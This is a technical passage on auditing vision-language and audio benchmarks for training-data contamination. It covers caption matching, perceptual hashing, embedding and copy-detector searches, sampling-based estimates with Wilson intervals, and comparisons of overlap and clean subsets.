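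No such inequality connects $M$ with $P$ or $E$. If a corpus contains every test image with a new description and none of the test captions, $M$ is 0% and both $P$ and $E$ are 100%. If it instead contains every test caption beside a different picture, $M$ is 100% and both $P$ and $E$ are 0%. The match rate is an upper bound on pair contamination as a whole only if every text that reveals an answer also matches the test caption. That condition easily fails, since a text like "tram blocked by parked van" can reveal the answer without matching the caption.

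Elazar and colleagues searched for text benchmarks and call their result an upper bound on exact-match contamination. That claim is suitably narrow and doesn't cover edited copies of a test item. The bound is also loose, because the search counted an item as a match if its input texts appeared anywhere in a document, even without the correct answer.

The inequality $V\le M$ also assumes that the auditor searched all the data the model learned from. If some images were no longer online when the developers downloaded the corpus, the full caption table covers more than the training data, so searching it still gives an upper bound, though a slightly looser one. For a model trained on all of LAION-5B, searching only Re-LAION-5B or a random sample does not guarantee an upper bound.

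The search program must also find every pair of captions that meets the matching criterion. Hashing whole captions finds all exact matches, but locality-sensitive hashing can miss fuzzy ones, and the match rate may then be too low to serve as an upper bound.

### One caption, many images

A high match rate doesn't imply much contamination, because websites use the same caption for different pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* provides a useful count of repeated captions because it removes duplicate images first. The paper samples 20 million pairs at random from LAION-400M and reduces each image to a 64-bit code based on its coarse pattern of light and dark. It treats images as duplicates if their codes differ in at most two bits, and keeps only one of them.

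Of the 17.9 million pairs that remained, 5.82% shared a caption with another pair. A few near-duplicate images also remained, such as crops shifted by a few pixels, but most of these repeats should be different pictures with the same caption. About 60% of the repeats involved captions that occurred exactly twice.

The sample was a twentieth of the corpus and contained roughly 10,000 pairs captioned "Patent Drawing", so LAION-400M as a whole probably has around 200,000. If a benchmark included a drawing with that caption, an exact caption search would flag it even if the drawing itself was not among them.

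In the same study, the researchers used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia as queries and wanted no copies of them in the LAION sample. They removed 53 pairs whose image duplicated a query image, then found 14 more whose caption exactly matched a query caption. A caption search would count those 14 as matches, although the image check had not identified them as duplicates.

Online shops are one source of repeated captions. Elazar and colleagues found that the most frequent captions in LAION-2B-en describe products and website features, and that one image server run by the e-commerce platform Shopify supplied about 6% of all pairs. Stock phrases are also common on Wikipedia. In the dataset that the 1,024 queries came from, "coat of arms" occurred 2,716 times and "Town hall" 2,361 times after duplicate images were removed.

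Repeated captions are a bigger problem for benchmarks whose text comes from the web than for those with long sentences written by annotators. A test caption such as "Town hall" will match a caption in almost any large corpus.

### What exact and fuzzy matching each limit

Exact matching misses a verbatim pair as soon as someone changes a word in the caption. Fuzzy matching guards against this. Let $V_\tau$ be the share of test items whose image is in the corpus with a text that has a similarity of at least $\tau$ to the test caption. By the same reasoning as before,

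$$V_\tau\le M(\tau)$$

At a threshold of 0.8, the match rate gives an upper bound on how many test images appear in the training data with an exact or lightly edited copy of their caption. This bound is looser than one based on exact matches alone, because every additional match raises it, even when the matching caption belongs to a different image, as with the caption about a tram behind a white car.

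Chan and colleagues describe exact matching as a lower bound, which may seem to contradict the argument that caption matches give an upper bound. They wanted to know how many images and videos in captioning datasets show something from another dataset's label list, and they counted an image if at least one of its captions contained a label word for word. By this count, 91.7% of COCO's images have a caption that mentions an object from COCO's own list. They rejected fuzzy matching because it produced many false positives, and accepted that exact matching would miss some real cases. For example, the label "playing baseball" doesn't match a caption that contains only "baseball".

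The exact match rate is a lower bound on the share of test captions that occur in the corpus in some form, because the search misses edited copies. It is an upper bound on $V$, because it also counts captions paired with the wrong image. An auditor who reports "an upper bound on contamination" should therefore state which kind of contamination they mean.

### Images that come with other text

The table shows the result an exact caption search would give for several image-caption pairs that a corpus might contain. The test question is again "What is blocking the tram?"

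| Image in the corpus | Text beside it | Caption match | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| test photograph | the annotator's sentence | yes | pair (verbatim) |
| another tram | the annotator's sentence | yes | none from the image |
| test photograph | "Tuesday, as usual" | no | image-only |
| test photograph | "tram blocked by parked van" | no | pair |
| test photograph | the annotator's sentence in French | no | pair |
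| test photograph | "A yellow tram waits behind a white van" | no | pair |

In the last four rows, the match rate is lower than the image exposure rate, and in three of them it is also lower than the pair contamination rate. Real examples exist for each row.

Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote COCO's captions. Chan and colleagues found that 99.9% of the captions for a single COCO image are distinct, compared with 85.3% for a clip in MSVD, a video dataset with shorter captions and more of them per clip. If workers with the same picture and the same instructions almost never write the same sentence, a photographer or a web editor is unlikely to write it either. One would therefore expect an exact match rate near zero for COCO and Flickr30k even if the corpus contained many of the test images.

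Web captions for the same image also vary. In the Wikipedia dataset used for *Back into Plato's Cave*, 24.6% of images had more than one caption, and 24,853 images had at least five different captions. Only 7.1% of captions belonged to more than one image, so an auditor who considers only coincidental matches would overlook the more common case in this dataset, which is an image with several captions.

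Some programs truncate text to a fixed length. If one cut the annotator's sentence after "van", 38 of its 58 characters would remain (excluding the full stop). The edit ratio with the full caption would be $1-20/58=0.66$, so the pair would fail a threshold of 0.8. A substring search for the full caption would also miss it. Truncation can produce a spike in text lengths. Elazar and colleagues found that nearly 1% of documents in The Pile, a text corpus, were exactly 8,194 characters long, and that these came from a truncated mathematics dataset. An auditor who finds a similar spike in caption lengths has reason to search for the first few words of each test caption too.

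Caption matching can miss contamination when the test captions and training captions are in different languages. COCO-CN contains Chinese captions that people wrote to describe 20,341 COCO images. In *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2023) used it to test an image generator that they had trained on COCO's English captions. They compared image lists and tested only on the 6,748 images from COCO's validation split, which the model had not seen. The other 13,593 came from the training split, 90% of which they had used for training. If they had tested on all of COCO-CN, the model would already have seen about 60% of the test images with English captions. Searching the English training captions for the Chinese sentences would have found nothing.

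Translation can also happen before training. Li and colleagues machine-translated COCO's English training captions for one of their methods, and they mention Chinese and Russian image generators whose developers used translated English captions. Searching such a corpus for the original English text would miss a translated test caption.

**Captions rewritten by a model.** In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on DataComp images with new captions from the captioning model BLIP2. Their best mixtures kept the original alt text for images it fitted well and used BLIP2 captions for others. If 30% of images keep their alt text and the rest get new captions, an auditor who searches the published alt text is searching the wrong text for 70% of the corpus. Nguyen and colleagues also describe LAION-COCO, a public set of 600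 million LAION-5B images with captions from an earlier version of BLIP.

Searching the new captions fixes only part of this, because the captioning model generates its own wording. Chance matches may also become more common, because these models reuse phrases. Nguyen and colleagues found 2.72 million distinct three-word sequences in a million BLIP2 captions, but only 1.97 million after the model was further trained on COCO. A model trained on COCO's captions also learns their style, so its description of an unrelated picture may happen to match a COCO test caption.

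Video datasets show the same gap between text and content. For *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) collected 55 million video clips and had a small vision-language model describe each in 20 words or fewer. They compared YouTube video identifiers with those in two benchmarks and found that their corpus shared 49 of the 885 source videos in MSR-VTT's test set and 33 of the 522 in MSVD's, though the corpus and benchmark clips may come from different parts of those videos. None of the benchmark captions entered the corpus with these videos, so a caption match could only have been a coincidence. The new captions may still reveal benchmark answers, because many describe the videos accurately. When the researchers checked 134 of them by hand, 106 were accurate and three badly misdescribed the video.

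### The AudioCaps case

The clearest measured example comes from sound recordings. Hochlehnert and colleagues also captioned the sound in 10 million clips, using a model called Audio Flamingo 3. They then trained retrieval models on these captions and tested the models on AudioCaps, a benchmark of short recordings with human-written captions. If Audio Flamingo 3 had learned from the test set, the retrieval models might have picked up some of that knowledge from its captions.

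The researchers compared the published lists of Audio Flamingo 3's training files with the test sets. Of AudioCaps' 975 test clips, 356 (36.5%) were in the training data, paired with text from AudioSet, a larger collection of labelled sounds, rather than from AudioCaps. They also found 367 matching clips from Clotho, a second benchmark, but all belonged to its training split.

More than a third of the AudioCaps test recordings were in Audio Flamingo 3's training data, but a caption search would have found almost none of this overlap. The inequality $V\le M$ still holds, because the model was not trained on the test clips with their test captions. Some of the shared recordings could nevertheless count as pair contamination under the definition used here, since a caption derived from AudioSet may describe the same sound in other words.

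Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested whether the overlap had helped their own models by repeating the evaluation for 140 training runs on 607 clips that Audio Flamingo 3 had not seen. Retrieval is easier with fewer clips to choose from, and shrinking the test from 963 clips to 607 raised recall at five (the share of queries with the right item among the top five results) by about 8.3 points. They therefore compared results on the unseen clips with results on a random set of 607.

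| Models | Audio to text | Text to audio |
|---|---|---|
| trained on Audio Flamingo 3's captions | −1.20 points | −3.49 points |
| trained on other data only | −2.56 points | −3.09 points |

Both groups did worse on the clean clips. If the captions had passed on an advantage, the first group should have lost clearly more. It lost less in one direction and slightly more in the other, so the overlap probably doesn't explain its results. The experiment doesn't show how much Audio Flamingo 3's own score on AudioCaps would change, because the models tested learned only from its captions.

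### Proxy corpora

When an auditor searches a proxy corpus such as LAION, the caption match rate is an upper bound on the share of benchmark image-caption pairs that appear verbatim in the proxy. It is an upper bound for the real training data only if the proxy contains all of that data, which an auditor usually can't check when the data are closed. For example, a private collection of licensed photographs could contain the whole benchmark even if none of it appears in LAION.

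Even well-known stand-ins can differ from the originals. Elazar and colleagues list a model for nine of their ten corpora, and for six of the nine they note that the model's developers used a different or private version. The six include LAION-2B-en, which they list with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. OpenAI never released the original GPT-2 data and described it only briefly, so nobody outside the company can tell how similar the two are.

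A match rate from a proxy corpus is best reported as the rate for that proxy. If several independent proxies all contain a test caption, the real corpus is more likely to contain it too, but a low match rate in every proxy still does not give an upper bound on contamination in the real corpus.

### Turning the bound into an estimate

An auditor who can look at some of the images can replace the bound with an estimate. The method is to split the test items into those with a caption match and those without, inspect a random sample of each, and combine the results:

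$$\text{rate}=\text{match rate}\times\text{precision}+\text{non-match rate}\times\text{miss rate}$$

Precision is the share of matched items that are contaminated, and the miss rate is the share of unmatched items that are contaminated. The first term removes coincidental matches from the match rate, and the second adds contaminated items that the caption search missed.

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, with image exposure as the quantity to estimate. A fuzzy search flags 150 items, so the match rate is 15%. The auditor inspects 60 of the 150 and finds that the corpus contains the test image for 12 of them, which gives a precision of 20%. An image search for 200 of the other 850 items finds three, a miss rate of 1.5%. The estimate is

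$$0.15\times0.20+0.85\times0.015=0.03+0.01275\approx4.3\%$$

or about 43 items, compared with the 150 that the caption search flagged. Roughly 30 of the 43 are among the flagged items, so the recall of the caption search is about 70%.

The estimate can also exceed the match rate. Suppose a second invented benchmark of 1,000 items has captions written by annotators, and only 20 of them match. The auditor inspects all 20 and finds one test image. An image search for 200 of the remaining 980 items finds 18 of their images, or 9%. The estimated rate of image exposure is $0.02\times0.05+0.98\times0.09$, or 8.9%. This is more than four times the match rate of 2%, so the match rate is not an upper bound on image exposure here.

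To estimate pair contamination, the auditor also reads the text beside each image. Suppose that in the first benchmark the text gives the answer for all 12 matched items, but for only one of the three images found among the unmatched items. The miss rate for pair contamination is then 0.5%, and the estimate of pair contamination is 3.4%. The other 0.9 points of image exposure are image-only contamination.

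When inspecting matches, the auditor should sample test items rather than rows of the corpus, because otherwise a few captions like "Patent Drawing" will fill the sample. The auditor should then check every matching row for each sampled item. If a caption has 200,000 matches and only one shows the test image, checking a single random match will almost certainly miss it. When a caption has this many matches, image embeddings can be used to put the most similar pictures first.

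A matched item's test image can also appear elsewhere in the corpus with a different text. Estimating image exposure therefore requires an image search for the sampled items in both groups. Any copy the search misses makes the estimate too low.

Dead links also make the precision uncertain. If 10 of the 60 sampled items in the first example had matches only on pages that no longer exist, and the auditor found the test image for 12 of the other 50, the precision could be between 12/60 and 22/60, or 20% to 37%. Leaving out the 10 items would give 24%, but this assumes that the missing images matched as often as those still online. For LAION-400M, the auditor can use the published image embeddings to compare images even when the original file is gone.

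### Confidence intervals

The match rate has no sampling error if the auditor searches for every test caption. The precision and the miss rate do, because they come from samples. When a sample contains only a few contaminated items, the usual "plus or minus" formula is unreliable and can even give a negative lower limit. The Wilson interval works better. For a share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ items, its limits are

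$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. For the first invented benchmark, this gives the following values.

| Group | Items | Inspected | Test image found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| caption match | 150 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 11.8% to 31.8% |
| no caption match | 850 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |

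Adding up the two lower limits and the two upper limits would make the combined interval too wide, because both samples are unlikely to be off in the same direction by so much. Instead, the auditor can weight the distance from each estimate to its limit by the size of the group, and combine the distances as a root of squares. With the upper limits, this gives

$$0.043+\sqrt{(0.15\times0.118)^2+(0.85\times0.028)^2}\approx0.073$$

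The same calculation with the lower limits gives 0.028. The estimate of 4.3% therefore has an approximate 95% interval of 2.8% to 7.3%, well below the match rate of 15%. The interval is slightly wider than necessary because the formula does not account for the auditor having already inspected 40% of the matched items and almost a quarter of the others.

If the auditor checked the remaining 90 matched items and the precision stayed at 20%, the matched group would have no sampling error, and the interval would shrink to about 3.4% to 6.7%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the unmatched items. Their miss rate is low, but there are so many of them that a small error in that rate has a large effect on the overall estimate.

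If a sample of $n$ unmatched items contains no test images that are in the corpus, the miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 200 items, this is 1.5%, so up to 13 of the 850 unmatched items could be in the corpus.

Published precision figures have the same uncertainty. Elazar and colleagues' 7% for phone numbers in LAION-2B-en, for example, comes from 100 inspected hits, and its Wilson interval runs from 3.4% to 13.7%. That sample is large enough to show that most matches are false, but any count corrected with that precision is uncertain by a factor of about four.

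## Matching the images themselves

An auditor who compares images can find a test image in the training data regardless of the text that accompanies it. Comparing images is harder than comparing text, though, because websites shrink and crop images, convert them to other formats and overlay logos. A method that tolerates these changes will also wrongly match some different images that look alike.

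### Hashes of files and pixels

The strictest test is whether two images are identical. Two files with the same picture can have different hashes, because a file also stores details such as the date. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* by hashing the decoded pixels. They converted every pixel to three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue, then hashed these values together with the image's width and height. Without the width and height, the pixel values are one long list, so a plain white image of 200 by 300 pixels would have the same hash as one of 300 by 200.

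Zhang and colleagues used this method on Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings for image captions. Researchers use these ratings to train and test captioning metrics, programs that score how well a caption describes an image. In Spica, 75,535 image identifiers referred to 61,571 different images. The training and test splits shared no identifiers, yet 1,289 of the 3,287 test images (39.2%) were also in the training split.

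A pixel hash changes completely if a single pixel value changes. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards some detail, so a re-saved copy usually has a new hash, even if it is the same size and looks the same. To find out how much they had missed, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search, also accepting images with very similar embeddings and captions with small differences. The four largest overlaps rose by less than one percentage point.

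Exact matching worked well there because the collections had taken their images from shared sources. Copies on the web are more likely to have changed, and downloading can alter them too. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, shrank every image whose longer side exceeded 512 pixels when they downloaded the images for CommonPool. If the tram photograph was 2,000 pixels wide, even an untouched copy on Flickr would have entered that collection with different pixels. The number of exact matches in a web corpus is therefore a lower bound on image exposure, and probably well below the true number.

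### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. The best-known method, pHash, has several versions, and a common one works as follows:

1. Convert the image to shades of grey and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Describe the small image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, using the discrete cosine transform.
3. Keep the strengths of the 64 coarsest patterns and discard the rest.
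4. Write a 1 for each strength above the median of the 64 and a 0 for each of the others.

If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$, the strength of a pattern is, apart from a constant factor,

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{31}\sum_{y=0}^{31} I(x,y)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{64}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{64}$$

where $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 7. Higher values of $u$ and $v$ stand for finer patterns across and down the image. The result is a 64-bit code, and the distance between two images is the number of bits in which their codes differ.

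Shrinking and compression mostly affect fine detail, which the code leaves out, so the newspaper's smaller copy of the tram photograph should have almost the same code as the original. Cropping is a bigger problem because it moves everything in the frame. Mirroring an image reverses the sign of $F(u,v)$ for every odd $u$, which affects 32 of the 64 strengths and changes most of the corresponding bits. An auditor can find mirrored copies by also hashing a mirrored version of each test image, but there are too many possible crops to hash them all.

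In a big corpus, the number of false matches depends heavily on how many differing bits the auditor allows. If the bits of unrelated images were as random as coin flips, comparing 1,000 test images with 400 million others would almost certainly produce no chance matches at a limit of two bits, but about 4,000 at a limit of ten. Real codes are less random, so they will produce more. Pictures with a plain background are particularly prone to false matches, because at 32 by 32 pixels little remains to tell them apart.

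OpenCLIP's developers used pHash to compare LAION-400M with their benchmarks and, according to Ramos and colleagues, found overlaps of 1% to 5%. Developers of other models have reported overlaps ranging from less than 1%, for a collection of Instagram images, to 21.5%, for one of CLIP's benchmarks. Each group used a different detector, so the differences between these figures don't reliably reflect differences between the training sets.

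### Searching by embedding

In a nearest-neighbour search, the auditor embeds each test image with an encoder such as CLIP's, finds the closest image in the corpus, and flags the test image if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings reaches a threshold. LAION-400M's published embeddings save much of this work.

Comparing every test image with every corpus image is exact but slow for a large corpus. Search software such as Faiss, which Ramos and colleagues used, can build an index so that each query checks only the most promising parts of the corpus, but this can miss the true nearest neighbour. When Ramos and colleagues put all of LAION-400M into one index, the search worked poorly, so they built a separate index for each million images.

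They also noticed that LAION's published embeddings did not fully match those from CLIP's official code because the images had been resized differently. They fixed this by resizing the test images the way LAION had. An auditor can check for such errors by downloading some corpus images, embedding them again and confirming that searching with each one returns its own entry.

Before searching LAION, Ramos and colleagues tested the method on Flickr30k. They chose 5,000 of its 31,783 images at random, altered them and searched the full set for the originals. The alterations included flips, rotations, crops of 20 to 100 pixels on each side, blurring, noise, shrinking and changes of colour. All three encoders they compared found every original when the query image was unaltered. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, performed best on changes of colour but poorly on crops and rotations.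 CLIP performed well on crops, mirroring, noise and shrinking. Ramos and colleagues chose CLIP, partly because cropping is common among real copies and partly because LAION's embeddings come from it.

That test only measured whether the original was the closest image in the set. In a real audit, the test image may not be in the corpus, so the auditor also needs a similarity threshold. Ramos and colleagues use 0.98 for hard leakage and 0.95 for soft leakage. The search flagged all the unaltered images at both thresholds, but it flagged only 8% of the altered ones at 0.98 and 16% at 0.95.

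They accepted this low recall to avoid false matches. At 0.98 there were none, and at 0.95 the false positive rate was at most 2.08 in ten million. With 5,000 queries and 31,782 wrong images for each, or about 159 million wrong pairs, that rate corresponds to 33 false matches. At the same rate, each test image would have about 85 false matches among the roughly 407 million images in LAION-400M. The actual rate there must be far lower, because most test images had no match in LAION. A false positive rate measured on a small collection is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a corpus thousands of times larger.

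Low recall makes it hard to estimate how many copies the search missed. Suppose all the matches it found were real, and it found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones. If half of the copies in the corpus were unaltered, the overall recall would be 58%, and a measured overlap of 4.6% would mean a true overlap of 7.9%. If only a tenth were unaltered, the true overlap would be almost 19%. Nobody knows the real proportion. Recall for altered copies on the web may also be better than 16%, because the test alterations included inverted colours and rotations by 135 degrees, which are surely rarer there than mild compression.

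### Trained copy detectors

CLIP's training pulls images with similar descriptions together. Photographs of two different yellow trams should therefore have similar embeddings, which is useful for classification but not for finding copies. A copy detector is instead trained to pull altered versions of one picture together and push all other pictures apart, even if they show the same kind of object. OpenAI trained a duplicate detector of this kind to check CLIP's benchmarks.

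Gadre and colleagues removed test images from CommonPool using a copy detector by Shuhei Yokoo, which had won first place in Facebook AI's Image Similarity Challenge, a competition in finding altered copies. They compared the detector with CLIP on the challenge's data and chose a threshold of 0.604169. The table lists their results beside those from Flickr30k.

| Detector | Similarity threshold | Test data | Copies found | Flagged pairs that were copies |
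|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98 | altered Flickr30k images | 8% | 100% |
| CLIP | 0.95 | altered Flickr30k images | 16% | not reported |
| CLIP | 0.96 | Image Similarity Challenge | 2% | 90% |
| copy detector | 0.604169 | Image Similarity Challenge | 80% | 90% |

At 90% precision, the copy detector found 40 times as many copies as CLIP. Their similarity thresholds are not comparable because each network spreads its embeddings differently, so a similarity of 0.6 can be strong evidence of copying with one network and very weak evidence with another.

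Gadre and colleagues ran a second test with alterations more typical of the web. They took about 140,000 images, a fifth of their evaluation data, added 560,000 random images from LAION-2B as distractors, and applied compression, mirroring, rotation, stretching and conversion to greyscale. The copy detector did better than CLIP on almost every change except extreme stretching. At high recall, a CLIP-based filter would have removed more than twice as much data. To check the whole pipeline, they also passed ImageNet's training images through it, and the detector recognised all of them as duplicates.

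The filter flagged about 2.8% of the 16.8 billion images they had downloaded, or about 470 million. This percentage is a share of the training pool, whereas the rates for LAION are shares of a benchmark. The evaluation sets together had roughly 700,000 images, so the filter flagged an average of about 670 web images for each test image. A few famous pictures may have thousands of copies, but an average this high suggests that many of the flagged images were not copies.

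False matches do little harm when filtering a training corpus, because losing some harmless images from a pool of billions matters less than missing a test image. In an audit, however, every false match raises the reported contamination rate. A threshold that works well for filtering may therefore be too loose for measuring overlap, unless someone checks the matches.

### Overlap rates in LAION and beyond

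With their CLIP thresholds, Ramos and colleagues found the following shares of test images in LAION-400M, adding hard and soft leakage together.

| Benchmark | Test images flagged in LAION-400M |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

The two highest rates are related, because TextCaps took its images from OpenImages. For both, about 3% of the test images had a match at 0.98 or above, and the rest of the overlap was soft. OpenCLIP's developers searched the same corpus with pHash and found an overlap of 1.0% to 1.3% for ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k. The embedding search gave a similar result for Flickr30k but flagged about four times as many images as pHash for ImageNet and COCO.

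The LAION rates reported by Ramos and colleagues are estimates with errors in both directions, rather than lower bounds. They call their results conservative because the search misses many altered copies, but their soft category also includes different photographs of the same person or object, which push the rate up. Such photographs are common even within one dataset. The soft overlap between COCO's 2017 validation and training splits, for example, was 3%.

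All these rates are far below the 84.46% reported in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*. That figure is the highest among nine combinations of a benchmark (SEEDBench, MMBench or MME) with a public corpus, so it isn't typical. Corpus size can't explain the gap, because the largest of these corpora, LAION-100M, has only a quarter as many images as LAION-400M.

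A more likely explanation is the threshold of 0.9. The researchers chose it after a pilot experiment in which pairs above 0.9 looked very similar, but they don't report how many of those pairs were copies. Ramos and colleagues found that 271 images in ImageNet's validation split had a match in LAION at 0.98 or above, and another 2,281 had one between 0.95 and 0.98. Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.95 therefore multiplied the count by about nine. Lowering it again to 0.9 brings in many more pictures that share a subject and a composition, such as two trams photographed from the same side of the street.

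The choice of benchmark can also raise the rate. If a benchmark's makers took its images from one of the corpora being searched, any method will find most of them there, and the overlap is real. Without checking the matched pairs, an auditor can't tell how much of the 84.46% comes from real copies rather than lookalikes, so the figure is best read as the share of test images with a similar picture in the corpus. To separate copies from lookalikes, an auditor could repeat the search at similarity thresholds of 0.95 and 0.98 and inspect a sample of pairs from each range.

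### Inspecting the flagged pairs

Even a good copy detector can produce many false matches. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding*, trained a model on 26.9 million web images and tested it on 25,417 images with long captions. They searched for overlap using the same copy detector and threshold as Gadre and colleagues. The detector flagged 1,195 candidate pairs. They inspected these by hand and confirmed only 15 overlapping test images, or 0.06% of the test set.

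If each flagged pair had involved a different test image, an auditor who skipped the inspection would have reported an overlap of 4.7%, almost 80 times too high. The detector's precision was 90% on the challenge data but only about 1% here, though it may have worked just as well on individual pairs. Comparing 25,417 test images with 26.9 million others gives about 680 billion pairs, so the roughly 1,180 false matches amount to fewer than two errors per billion pairs. There were very few real copies to find, and precision depends on how common copies are, so a figure from one collection can't be carried over to another.

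Inspection removes false matches but can't recover copies the detector missed. If the detector found 80% of the copies, as it did on the challenge data, the true number would be about 19 instead of 15.

The person checking a pair has to decide whether both images come from the same original. A second picture taken a moment after the tram photograph will show the same tram, van and street, but a pedestrian will have moved or a shadow will fall differently. Two images can still come from the same original if one has been cropped or has a logo, as long as the remaining details agree.

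Medical images are especially difficult to match, as SLAKE's false matches among 1.85 million figures from medical papers show. The two rates in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, 19.8% and 4.2%, come from a smaller and a larger version of the SigLIP encoder. The smaller version flagged 19 images and the larger one four, which implies a test set of about 96. With so few images, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 13% to 29% for the first rate and 2% to 10% for the second. The two versions flagged 20 different images in total, so only three were flagged by both.

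The researchers inspected the 20 pairs and ruled out 19 because the anatomy, position markers or dates differed. The remaining pair was ambiguous and could be a duplicate. Some figures were the closest match for more than one SLAKE image. One figure can't be a copy of two different patients' scans, so this is another sign that the encoder was responding to the type of scan. No radiologist reviewed the pairs, but even if the ambiguous pair is a real copy, the confirmed overlap is about 1% rather than 20%.

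The thresholds correspond to cosine similarities of 0.982 and 0.985, slightly stricter than the 0.98 that Ramos and colleagues used for identical photographs, although with a different encoder.

### Calibrating on images that cannot overlap

An auditor can avoid borrowing a threshold by measuring how often the detector flags images that are certainly not in the corpus, such as photographs taken after it was complete. Every match for these control images is false, so the share flagged is the false positive rate for comparing one image with the entire corpus. This is more useful than a rate per pair of images because it already accounts for the size of the corpus.

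The control images have to resemble the benchmark. In the medical study, the researchers first set their thresholds by sampling 5,000 figures from the corpus and finding each one's nearest neighbour among the others. They chose the distance within which only 1% of these figures had a neighbour. The corpus contains all kinds of figures, but SLAKE consists of standard views such as chest X-rays, which have much closer neighbours than most figures do. A threshold that flags 1% of all figures can therefore flag far more than 1% of X-rays, even if none of them are copies.

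They then ran the detector on several sets of control images. It found no matches among 2,000 paintings or 2,000 everyday photographs, but these are a weak test because they look nothing like medical scans. The closest painting was at eight times the threshold distance. A better control is VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images from a source outside the corpus. The smaller encoder flagged 4.88% of it and the larger one 0.89%.

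The study's summary compares SLAKE's 19.8% with a rate of less than 0.9% for VQA-RAD, but these figures come from different encoders. One encoder gives 19.8% for SLAKE and 4.88% for VQA-RAD, and the other gives 4.2% and 0.89%. With either encoder, SLAKE's rate is four to five times VQA-RAD's, rather than the more than twenty times that the summary's figures give. The units also differ slightly, because the VQA-RAD rates count questions, and several questions can share an image.

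With a suitable control, an auditor can correct the measured rate. Let $f$ be the share of test images that the detector flags, $c$ the share of control images it flags, and $r$ its recall. If $t$ is the true overlap, then

$$f=t\,r+(1-t)\,c\qquad\text{and so}\qquad t=\frac{f-c}{r-c}$$

For SLAKE and the smaller encoder, the correction gives $(0.198-0.049)/(1-0.049)$, or 15.7%, assuming perfect recall, but inspection confirmed at most one real copy among about 96 images. The estimate is too high because VQA-RAD is still not similar enough to SLAKE, whose images apparently have closer neighbours in the corpus for reasons other than copying. Calibration is good for choosing a threshold and spotting a detector that flags too much, but the final count should come from inspected pairs.

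### Matching image and text together

After finding a test image in the corpus, an auditor still has to check whether the text beside it gives the answer. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* used GPT-4 for this check and reported a highest rate of 33.13% for such cases.

This is the right thing to check, but the result depends on the image search before it. At a threshold of 0.9, the search may return a different photograph of a tram behind a van. Its caption will give the right answer to "What is blocking the tram?", even though the test photograph is not in the corpus. The 33.13% may include many such coincidences, so it is not a reliable estimate of the pair contamination rate.

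Easy questions cause a similar difficulty, because almost any caption of a photograph can answer a question like "Is there a tram in the picture?" An auditor can estimate how often this happens by giving the judge captions from similar images that are known not to be copies. If these captions answer 25% of the questions and the captions of confirmed copies answer 30%, most of the 30% is weak evidence of leaked answers. The judge should also read the text beside every copy of a test image, because one copy may have an empty title and another a full description.

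Zhang and colleagues used exact matching for both parts. In their collections, a test sample consists of an image, a caption to be judged and a human score. They sorted each sample into one of three groups, depending on the training set:

- duplicated, if the training set contains the image with the same caption and a human score;
- image only, if it contains the image but only with other captions;
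- unseen image, if it does not contain the image.

The table shows the results for several combinations.

| Training set | Test set | Duplicated | Image only | Unseen image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spica | Polaris | 68.4% | 22.9% | 8.7% |
| Nebula | Polaris | 50.2% | 29.6% | 20.2% |
| Polaris | Spica | 43.3% | 11.7% | 45.0% |
| Polaris | Nebula | 24.4% | 1.3% | 74.3% |
| Spica | Composite | under 0.1% | 47.6% | 52.4% |

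The last row shows why the split is useful. Almost half of the samples in Composite, an older benchmark of the same kind, have an image that is also in Spica's training set, but only one of its 11,982 samples appears there with the same caption. A search for images alone would therefore make Composite look heavily contaminated. For Polaris, in contrast, most of the overlap with Spica includes the answers. After averaging the ratings for each image and caption, Zhang and colleagues found the same score in both datasets for 96.7% of the duplicated pairs.

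As with caption matches, the percentages depend on what counts as one item. Polaris stores every rating as a separate sample, so a caption with eight ratings counts eight times. The duplicated captions tend to have several ratings. Spica's training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test set when every rating is counted, as in the table, but 32% when each image-caption pair is counted once.

The three groups need one change for a web corpus. A pair counts as a duplicate only if the caption is identical, so the tram photograph captioned "tram blocked by parked van" would fall in the image-only group even though the caption gives the answer. An auditor can keep the groups but replace the exact caption match with the answer check, applied only to pairs that a person has confirmed as copies.

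## Measuring how far overlap changes a score

An auditor who knows which test items are in the training data can split the benchmark into an overlap subset, with those items, and a clean subset, with the rest. The auditor can compare the model's accuracy on the two subsets using answers the model has already given, but deciding how much of the difference comes from contamination is harder.

### All minus clean

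Let $w$ be the share of test items in the overlap subset. Let $O$, $C$ and $A$ be the model's accuracy on the overlap subset, the clean subset and the whole benchmark. The overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$A=wO+(1-w)C$$

Subtracting $C$ from both sides gives

$$A-C=w\,(O-C)$$

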